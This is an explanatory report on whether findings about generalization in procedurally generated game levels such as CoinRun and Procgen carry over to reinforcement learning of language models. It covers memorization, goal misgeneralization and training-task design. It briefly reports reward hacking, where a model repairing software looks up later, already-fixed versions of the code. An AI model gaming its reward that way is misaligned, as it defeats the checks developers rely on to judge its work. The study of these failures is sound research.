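# Whether lessons from procedurally generated game levels transfer to reinforcement learning of language models

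## Training game agents and training language models

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. A scoring rule assigns a reward to the outcome of the program's actions, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI used it to train agents on video games with randomly generated levels, and the agents had to practise on hundreds or thousands of levels before they played unfamiliar ones well. AI companies now apply reinforcement learning to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, using large collections of generated tasks such as maths questions, broken software to repair and spreadsheets to fill in. The game results raise the question of whether a language model also needs thousands of tasks, and whether those could all be maths questions or must come from many different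 settings.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) wrote that they expected their findings from CoinRun, a simple platform game they designed, to hold in more complex settings. Many researchers who train language models work on the same assumption. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, call variety of tasks and environments crucial for preventing overfitting, in which a model succeeds on its training material by relying on peculiarities of that material.

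Game levels cost almost nothing, but good tasks for language models are expensive. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training environments. Several of them put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, so ten thousand tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Generating tasks automatically is the obvious way to lower the cost. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes WorkForge, a system that researchers at Tencent and Fudan University used to produce 16,665 office-style tasks in 40 professional domains.

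### How reinforcement learning works

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, behind obstacles that kill on contact. A neural network called the policy controls the character. At each time step, the policy receives the current image of the game (the observation) and outputs a probability for each possible action, such as jumping or moving right. An action is sampled from these probabilities, and the game advances one step. An episode is one play-through, which ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. Only collecting the coin earns a reward, and its size is fixed. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

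Policy gradient methods do this in batches. The agent plays some episodes, and each action then receives an advantage, a number for how much better things turned out than a baseline had predicted. Training shifts the network's weights θ in the direction

average over steps t of ∇θ log πθ(a_t | s_t) · A_t

where πθ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to action a_t in situation s_t, and A_t is the advantage. A positive advantage pushes that probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The formula contains no example of a better action than the ones the agent tried. Behaviour that the starting policy never produces earns no reward and gets no direct reinforcement, which is one reason to expect the starting point to matter.

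Two algorithms account for most of the experiments on both sides. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, keeps each update small: once an action's probability has moved about 20 per cent in the direction its advantage favours, the objective offers nothing for moving it further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit at all. PPO takes its baseline from a second neural network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network, samples a group of answers to the same question, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline:

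A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token (a word or piece of a word) of the right answers receives an advantage of about +1.7, and every token of the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why some of the people who spoke to Barber and Denain want tasks that the current model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A collection of ten thousand problems may therefore contain far fewer that the model can learn from at a given point in training.

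### Levels and tasks from a generator

Procedural generation means producing content with a randomized program instead of by hand. The program starts from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. CoinRun has 2^32 possible seeds. Its generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games built on the same principle. Procgen also varies the artwork and where and when objects appear. An experimenter can count the training levels exactly and test the agent on levels it has never seen, which is hard to do in a game with a dozen hand-made levels.

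The method has a close counterpart in work on language models. In *Tev* (2026), a seed and a size setting determine a complete miniature world, such as the customers, products and transactions of a retail warehouse. A program checks that world for consistency, and the pipeline then builds the environment backward from it. This order guards against a failure peculiar to such tasks, in which a separately generated environment, instruction and checker each look valid but describe different problems. WorkForge instead collects real files from the web, about 42 per workspace on average, and writes tasks around facts in them, so generated tasks do not always come from a seed.

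### Pretraining and verifiable rewards

A CoinRun agent starts reinforcement learning with random weights and at first acts at random, whereas a language model has already been pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Pretraining alone can supply considerable skill. In one experiment in *DeepSeekMath*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 2.9 to 20.5 per cent after further training on 150 billion tokens of mathematical text, without any reward signal. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on example answers. The model therefore begins reinforcement learning with what may be called a pretraining prior, a range of behaviours whose probabilities the policy gradient then adjusts.

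*Tulu 3* (2024) gave the now common name to the kind of reinforcement learning that often follows, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each answer and pays a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing if it is not. The training set held 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K, 7,500 from the harder MATH collection, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check. For code, as *DéjàQ* (2026) explains, the checker may be a test suite. The objective has a second term:

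average of [ v(x, y) − β · KL(πθ ‖ π_ref) ]

Here v(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the one it started from, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. CoinRun's recipe does nearly the opposite by adding a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions random, because an agent that starts from random weights has no learned behavior to preserve and needs to explore.

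*Tulu 3* also offers an early hint that the starting model affects generalization as well as speed. A weaker starting model matched a stronger one's reward on the training questions, but the stronger one usually did better on the test set.

### One frame for levels and prompts

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out a formal framework that covers both kinds of training. Each episode begins with a context c, drawn from a distribution p(c). The context stays the same throughout the episode and determines everything about it except the set of available actions: the starting situation, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what earns reward. The context is the level seed in Procgen, and the prompt with its checker and any files in RLVR. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) writes the RLVR objective in this form, as an average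 over problems drawn from a dataset.

Training uses n sampled contexts c_1 to c_n. If R(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c, then

generalization gap = (1/n) Σ R(π, c_i) − average of R(π, c) over fresh draws of c from p

A student who scores 95 on the practice papers and 70 on the exam has a gap of 25. But a policy that acts at random has a gap of zero, and in some Procgen games Cobbe and colleagues saw small gaps only because the agents played badly on both training and test levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at test performance first and using the gap as a supplement. With language models, if the test questions come from a different benchmark than the training questions, the gap reflects both failure to generalize and any difference in difficulty.

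The phrase "fresh draws" is also ambiguous, because it could mean new levels of the same game or new games. Procgen's designers trained a separate agent for each game and tested it on new levels of that game. Their finding about thousands of levels therefore applies within a game, and does not show how many games an agent would need to train on before it could play a new one. For a language model, both the number of problems from one environment and the number of environments matter, where an environment is a generator of problems together with its rules, interface and reward check. A model may do well on new problems from a familiar environment and badly in a held-out environment, one that supplied no training problems.

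Published counts blur this distinction. Barber and Denain report that usage is not standardized, and that a simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks while a coding environment commonly contains just one. WorkForge's 16,665 "environments" are 16,665 tasks, each with its own workspace. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), which trained a 35-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the "100 verified environments" are 100 training tasks. This report would call both sets of tasks problems.

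| | Game agents (CoinRun, Procgen) | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on text, then usually fine-tuned |
| Observation | A 64 × 64 pixel colour image | The prompt and all text so far, including tool results |
| Actions | 15 game controls | The next token; runs of tokens form answers or tool calls |
| How the goal is conveyed | Only through reward | In words in the prompt, and through reward |
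| Contexts in training | 100 to 100,000 levels of one game, or an unlimited supply | 100 problems (*Envs-FORGE*), about 30,000 (*Tulu 3*), about 144,000 (*DeepSeekMath*) |
| Length of an episode | At most 1,000 steps in CoinRun, about 100 on average | At most 2,048 tokens per answer in *Tulu 3*; about 32 steps and 76,000 tokens in WorkForge |

The WorkForge row describes recorded attempts that WorkForge's developers used for supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but it gives a fair idea of how long office tasks run.

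The number of levels used to train game agents overlaps with the number of prompts used to train language models, but the agents visit each level far more often. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a post that accompanied the CoinRun work, gives an average episode of about 100 steps, so the 256 million steps of training amount to roughly 2.5 million episodes. An agent therefore plays each level about 25,000 times in a set of 100 levels, and about 160 times in a set of 16,000. In the GSM8K experiments of *Tulu 3*, the model went through its 7,473 questions about 13 times. An agent that has played a level 25,000 times has had far more opportunity to memorize it than a model that has seen a question 13 times.

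Training game agents and training language models differ in many other ways. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language agent's actions consist mostly of natural-language tokens, so its path through a task is largely a chain of written reasoning. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning and found the field splitting into two branches. One is built around language models and a "Semantic Prior", and the other around generalization within particular domains. CoinRun and Procgen fit naturally in the second branch.

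### Abilities and goals

Whether training carries over to new situations is two questions. The first is about abilities, and asks whether a trained system can do on unseen problems what it learned to do on the training problems. The generalization gap measures this, at least for problems from the same generator. Researchers still disagree about how far abilities carry over to other problems. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, what technical obstacle could most plausibly keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Millidge described systems that become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but never generalize beyond it, and thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already shows such generalization in practice. John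 Schulman, a co-author of CoinRun, Procgen and PPO, agreed that this was the most likely obstacle, and added that models keep getting held up wherever their judgment is weakest.

The other question is whether the system still pursues what its designers intended when the situation changes. The gap does not measure this. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that runs right and an agent that seeks coins collect the same reward on every training level and every new level from the same generator. Running right is a proxy goal, which earns as much reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues such a goal in a new situation, as CoinRun agents did when researchers later moved the coin.

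A language model is instruction-conditioned, meaning that it gets its goal in words at the start of each episode. Asking for the coin in the prompt might remove the ambiguity, but the checker that assigns the reward can still reward the wrong behaviour. The people who spoke to Barber and Denain called resistance to this problem, known as reward hacking, the most important quality of a training task. They gave the example of a model that repairs software by looking up later versions of the code in which someone had already fixed the fault. CoinRun's reward was correct, but its levels never separated the coin from the right-hand wall, whereas the software task directly rewarded a shortcut. In both cases, training strengthens a behaviour that nobody asked for, and a high score on new problems of the same kind does not reveal it.

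## How many game levels an agent needs before it generalizes

### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents on CoinRun for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, playing a random level from the set in each episode, and the ninth played a newly generated level in each episode. The researchers measured how often each agent collected the coin over 10,000 episodes, both on its training levels and on levels it had not seen, without further training. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets.

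They also compared two neural network designs. Nature-CNN, a common choice for Atari games, has three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. IMPALA-CNN is deeper. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, unseen levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
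| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the agent as well as on the game. Cobbe and colleagues called their smaller network's overfitting substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. Their deeper network had a gap between training and test performance of less than 2 percentage points at 4,000 levels, about the same as the smaller one had at 16,000.

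After training on only 100 levels, both networks solved about 67 per cent of unseen levels. For the later Procgen version of CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy that could not see the screen, and it still earned half the maximum reward. The two versions differ in some details, but the comparison suggests that 100 levels taught the agents rather little about new ones.

Larger networks generalized better to unseen levels in both CoinRun and Procgen, even though they have more room to memorize. Among agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, a network with more layers and twice as many channels per layer beat IMPALA-CNN, although the gains shrank beyond that size. In Procgen, larger networks also learned faster, and the smaller Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train.

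Cobbe and colleagues used the same 500-level setting to test four methods from supervised learning. L2 regularization penalizes large weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and batch normalization rescales the signals between layers. The fourth method covers random rectangles of the image with random colours. All four improved play on unseen levels. Combining all but dropout gave only slightly better results than the best single method, which the researchers took as a sign that the methods address similar causes of poor generalization.

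Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these. In one version, the game sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one, and in another, the training objective gave a larger bonus for unpredictable choices. This may have worked because a memorized sequence of button presses fails as soon as one press changes. But the researchers had little success combining randomness with the other remedies, and they pointed to earlier maze experiments in which similar methods often failed to prevent overfitting.

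### Two games that need memory

In CoinRun the way forward is always to the right. Cobbe and colleagues also built two games in which the agent has to explore and remember where it has been, so their network for those games included an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next.

CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins over platforms patrolled by monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns 9 more. After 2 billion steps, agents with 100 training levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on unseen ones. With 6,400 training levels, the averages were 11.7 and 11.4.

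In RandomMazes, the agent searches for the exit of a maze up to 25 cells wide and sees only the 9 × 9 patch around it. Agents needed far more levels to generalize in this game than in CoinRun, even though mazes look much simpler, so visual complexity is a poor guide to how many levels a game requires. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92 per cent of the training mazes and 68 per cent of new ones. The gap was still 12 points at 16,000 mazes and 6 points at 32,000, and it vanished only at about 128,000.

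### Procgen and the fixed sequence of levels

Cobbe and colleagues extended the measurement to the 16 Procgen games, training agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap.

In a separate test, Cobbe and colleagues stopped shuffling the levels. Every episode began on the same level, an agent that completed a level moved on to the next in a fixed order, and any failure ended the episode. Many older video games work this way, including those in the Atari collection, long a standard test for researchers. In most Procgen games the agents became competent on the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the levels were then put in random order, the agents' scores collapsed. The researchers concluded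 that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. A steadily rising training curve can therefore come entirely from memorizing one route, which only a test on other levels will reveal.

### Why OpenAI gave two numbers

OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the announcement of the suite, reports that agents need 500 to 1,000 levels before they can generalize to new ones, and sometimes need 10,000 to play new levels as well as familiar ones. The researchers recommended sets of 500 levels for comparing algorithms because that is roughly where training starts to improve performance on unseen levels. CoinRun shows the same progression, with no sharp threshold. IMPALA-CNN's score on unseen levels was 67 per cent after training on 100 levels, 80 per cent after 500 and 97 per cent after 8,000.

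The number of levels an agent needs varies with the game. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found that 1,000 levels were enough to close the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones in four tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. They put the number for the Procgen games Ninja and Climber at more than 10,000. The MiniGrid agents also learned with a different method, so the game may not account for the whole difference.

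In some games, training on 200 levels does not help an agent play new ones. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and compared them with a player that pressed buttons at random. In Heist, a maze game with keys and locks, agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.9 points on the training levels, against 3.5 for random play, but only 3.0 on unseen levels, against 3.2 for random play. In Miner, by contrast, where the player digs for diamonds, agents trained for only 8 million steps scored five times as much as random play on unseen levels.

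The Miner result also depended on how the agents chose their actions. They scored 5.9 when they sampled from their action probabilities, as they had in training, but the same networks scored 0.6, below random play, when they always took the most probable action. Keshari therefore recommends reporting how actions were chosen and a random player's score alongside any generalization gap.

### Why agents memorize small sets

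A network with random weights starts with no knowledge of ledges or enemies. It learns from pictures and rewards, so any visual feature that correlates with reward in the training levels can shape its behaviour. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained an agent on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding it for moving forward. A map of which pixels influenced the agent's choices highlighted the timer, the clouds and other background details, all of which change as the character advances. An agent that could see only the scoreboard reached the same training score of 5,000.

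Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced one source of such shortcuts to the way PPO agents usually work. Besides choosing actions, the agent predicts how much reward is still to come, and the two jobs share most of the network. Take two levels of Ninja, one with a black background and one with a blue background. Both begin with essentially the same scene, and in both the right move is to go right. But a trained agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. The goal is worth 10 points, and with Procgen's standard discount of 0.999 per step the predictions should be

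black level: 10 × 0.999^24 ≈ 9.76

blue level: 10 × 0.999^50 ≈ 9.51

Only the decoration in the opening scene indicates how long a level is, so the network has to link background colour to level length to predict reward well. The part of the network that chooses actions inherits that link. Raileanu and Fergus used separate networks for predicting reward and choosing actions, and got better play on unseen levels. GRPO has no reward predictor, so it does not create this particular pressure when training language models.

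Agents also have a more general reason to memorize levels, which would remain with any network design. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) compares memorizing to speed-running, in which a player who knows a level by heart rushes through it without looking out for hazards. On a small set of training levels, memorized routes can earn more than a careful strategy that works on any level, so maximizing reward favours the routes. To use them, the agent only has to recognize which level it is in. It may do so from the background or from the layout, for instance if just one training level has two enemies before the first platform. The layout is hard to hide because the agent also needs it to play.

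Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then fitted a simple classifier to guess the current level from the network's internal state. It was right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing. Across games and training methods, the generalization gap tended to be larger when the internal state contained more information about the level, with a correlation of 0.6.

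Garcin and colleagues relate this to an upper limit on the gap:

gap ≤ √( 2D² × I / n )

In this formula, n is the number of training levels, I measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which level it is in, and D is twice the largest expected return. If the behaviour identifies every level perfectly, I equals the natural logarithm of n. If a solved level in CoinRun counts as 1 and a failure as 0, D is 2, and the gap for such an agent is at most 0.61 with 100 levels and 0.07 with 16,000. Cobbe and colleagues observed gaps of 0.33 and 0.02 with the smaller network. The formula gives only an upper limit, but it shows why adding levels helps even if the agent still recognizes them.

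An agent can have a small gap and still play badly. When Garcin and colleagues steered training away from levels that the network had learned to recognize, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19 per cent and the gap shrank more than with any other method they tried. But those agents also scored worst on unseen levels, because they had learned less overall.

Repetition makes levels easier to memorize. At about 100 steps per episode, an agent trained on 500 CoinRun levels plays each one about 5,000 times, compared with about 160 times in a set of 16,000. Each visit can strengthen the link between a particular background and a particular route. As the set grows, each memorized route gets less practice and has to share the network with more of the others. But nearly every episode reinforces a general rule, such as jumping before a gap, however many levels there are.

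*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports experiments that fit this account. It randomly scrambled part of the reward, so that an agent could get a perfect training score only by memorizing. In some tests the agents memorized the rewards and then failed on new levels. In another, there were too many random rewards for the network to memorize, and it learned the real pattern as long as some of that pattern remained.

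All the CoinRun agents trained for the same number of steps, so those with more levels visited each level less often. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of less repetition. This matters for comparisons with language models, which may see each question far less often than the agents saw each level.

### Why training scores rose too

In supervised learning, the training score usually falls as the training set grows, because there is more to fit. In many Procgen games, agents' training scores also fell at first as the number of levels increased, but then rose. In CoinRun-Platforms, the average score on training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels.

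Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large random set contains both easy and hard levels. An agent first earns reward on the easy ones, and if what it learns there is general, it gets further in the hard ones. They did not test this explanation directly, but they found that removing the easy levels can stop learning altogether. In each of eight games, they trained PPO on a single difficult level for 200 million steps, and the average return was 0 every time. A random player almost never reaches the reward on such a level, so the policy gradient has almost no reward to learn from.

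*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) tested a curriculum in which level difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.01 whenever the agent won and fell by 0.01 whenever it lost. In Frogs, a road-crossing game, agents trained this way won 57 per cent of the hardest generated levels, while agents trained only on the hardest levels for the same 40 million steps won none. But in Boulderdash, a digging game, the curriculum agents never got past a difficulty of 0.2, and agents trained at full difficulty from the start did better. Developers of language models have since adopted adaptive difficulty too.

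### What the numbers depend on

The level counts come from agents that start with random weights. Andres and colleagues instead had agents in MiniGrid imitate recorded games before ordinary reinforcement learning. Imitating as few as two recordings could make the difference between later mastering a task and learning nothing. In Procgen, they found that the variety of the recordings mattered more than their quality. The study shows that some of the practice goes into basic skills that an agent could get elsewhere, but not that a better start reduces the number of levels needed. Imitation alone did not produce agents that could handle the full range of levels, and the reinforcement learning that followed in MiniGrid used 10,000 levels.

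A CoinRun agent also has to learn to interpret a small colour image, working out which patches are walls and which are saws despite a lot of misleading decoration. A model that reads text faces a different version of this problem. The difficulty of interpreting images doesn't fully explain the overfitting, however. RandomMazes has almost no decoration, but a maze can be identified by its layout alone, and Cobbe and colleagues saw similar overfitting there when they gave the agent smaller images.

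Most of the games test quick reactions. Procgen's designers aimed for games that depend on recognizing objects and responding to them, with little need for memory. RandomMazes, which does need memory, required the most levels in the CoinRun experiments, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the LSTM was part of the reason. If remembering and exploring make generalization harder, long tasks for language models could need more variety than CoinRun did.

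The unseen levels in these tests came from the same generator as the training levels. Justesen and colleagues also tested their agents on levels that people had designed. The Frogs agents that had won 57 per cent of the hardest generated levels won none of the human-designed ones. One of those levels began with a river on the starting row, which the generator never produced. In Solarfox, a game of collecting gems while dodging fireballs, agents did about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones, so the result depends on how well the generator covers what people would build. CoinRun's generator always put the coin at the far right, so training on any number of its levels could not teach an agent what to do when the coin was elsewhere.

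## Why many levels did not stop agents from learning the wrong goal

### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested whether CoinRun agents were seeking the coin or only running right. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version, with the coin in its usual place beside the right-hand wall. Then they tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

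An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens. Their trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A script that only cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.5 per cent. The researchers think the agent's small lead may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent.

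This behaviour could be described as "run right", but "go to the wall" would fit most levels equally well. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. However, the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and these were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The agent's actions had become tied to moving right and its reward predictions to reaching the wall, rather than to the coin.

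Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in only 2 per cent of levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped more.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result at DeepMind with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and about 100 million training levels. The agent still learned to run to the end of the level, even though it trained on ten thousand times as many levels as it took to close the generalization gap in the most demanding Procgen games. It earned nearly the same reward when the researchers made the coin invisible. When they instead varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

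### Mazes, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues saw similar failures in three other games. In the first, a mouse searches randomly generated mazes for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) repeated the experiment for regions up to size 10 and also found that agents given ordinary training generalized better as the region grew.

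Modest variation in position was therefore enough to teach agents to seek the coin, but not the cheese. One possible reason, which neither team tested, is that going to the usual location loses less reward in the maze. A mouse that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese and can find it with a short search, while an agent that jumps over the coin and runs on to the wall loses the whole reward.

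In the next maze game, the mouse earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so its location did not give the goal away. The test offered a yellow gem and a red line, and the agents went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Whether that is a mistake depends on which goal the designers intended, since training rewarded yellow things and line-shaped things equally.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why agents followed colour rather than shape. The original comparison was partly unfair because shrinking the image to the agent's 64 × 64 pixels erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a cleaner version and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the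 line when it was green.

The explanation is that screens encode yellow as red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training rewards both equally. Agents that relied on green would go to the green line, and agents that relied on red would go to the gem. On a plain black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between red and green lines predicted about half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so the channel explained much of the pattern but not all of it.

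Agents do not always favour colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, with a new maze in every episode. They then offered each agent pairs of objects it had not been trained to choose between. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, with crosses having the most influence and black the least. Brown and Young also trained many of the agents on a second object, and these agents were still attracted to features of the first, even when the second did not share them. Even with an endless supply of mazes, the features the agents pursued depended on which ones the network picked up easily and on the order of training.

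The last game, Keys and Chests, has no perfect proxy. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth fetching. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, which only delayed the reward. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in their own inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to value keys because keys come up more often than rewards, which makes them easier to learn from.

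### Two kinds of variety

According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal only if its training levels are varied enough to teach robust abilities and some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may still learn the intended goal.

An agent that has memorized 100 levels will often fall into a pit on a new level before it matters which goal it learned. Training on more levels stops the memorizing, so an agent that learned the wrong goal can become skilled enough to reach the wrong place on a new level.

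To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues estimated whether a path was more likely to come from a system pursuing some goal or from a simple rule that maps what is directly ahead to a move. They tested this on paths they constructed in a 20 × 20 grid. The estimated probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9 per cent for a path that led reliably to the goal's old location, and about 7 per cent for aimless wandering that only occasionally joined a memorized route. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so in the games they judged by watching the agents.

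More levels from the same generator therefore protect against memorizing. Preventing agents from learning the wrong goal requires levels where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the goal lead to different behaviour, and the original CoinRun generator produces none.

Levels that separate the intended goal from a wrong one need not look unusual, and may only need to last longer. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of them, so the agent learned to go for shields. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept gathering shields it no longer needed instead of focusing on apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents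 trained on the full 200.

### Why rare exceptions teach slowly

Suppose that a fraction p of the training levels separates the proxy from the goal, and that an agent following the proxy earns Δ less than it could on each of them. It loses nothing on the other levels, so its average loss is

loss = p × Δ

In CoinRun, the agent that ran to the right collected about 59 per cent of moved coins, while the best agents solve about 98 per cent of ordinary levels. If a collected coin counts as 1, and a coin-seeking agent could do as well with moved coins as the best agents do on ordinary levels, Δ is roughly 0.98 − 0.59 = 0.39.

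| Share of levels with a moved coin (p) | Average loss from running right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.0004 |
| 2 per cent | 0.008 |
| 10 per cent | 0.039 |

The best agents still fail about 2 per cent of ordinary levels, a loss of 0.02. At p = 2 per cent, learning to seek the coin would gain them less than half as much as eliminating those failures. The formula does not include the total number of levels, so training on ten times as many levels with the same p leaves the loss unchanged. Similarly, generating ten thousand maths problems would not increase the loss from relying on a shortcut that works on all of them.

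Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If p, the share of training levels that separate the goals, is no larger than ε, then at least one policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy on every level, because doing so lowers the average training return by at most p. With p and ε both at 0.01, that policy could lose no more than 0.01 in training but more than half of the maximum return afterwards, in a world where every level separates the goals. The theorem shows that training can end at such a policy, but not how likely that is.

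They measured the likelihood in three grid-world games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues, varying p from 0.001 to 10 per cent and generating new levels throughout training. In the game with cheese in the corner and in Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until p reached about 10 per cent. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the agents learned to go to the dish, a p of about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

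The threshold also depended on how conspicuous the proxy was. The researchers had deliberately encoded the dish six times in the agent's input and the cheese only once. When they encoded both once, ordinary training did fairly well even with small values of p. Longer training helped a little. In the dish game, agents with p at 0.1 per cent gradually stopped going for the wrong object after 200 million steps, but for smaller values of p even 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

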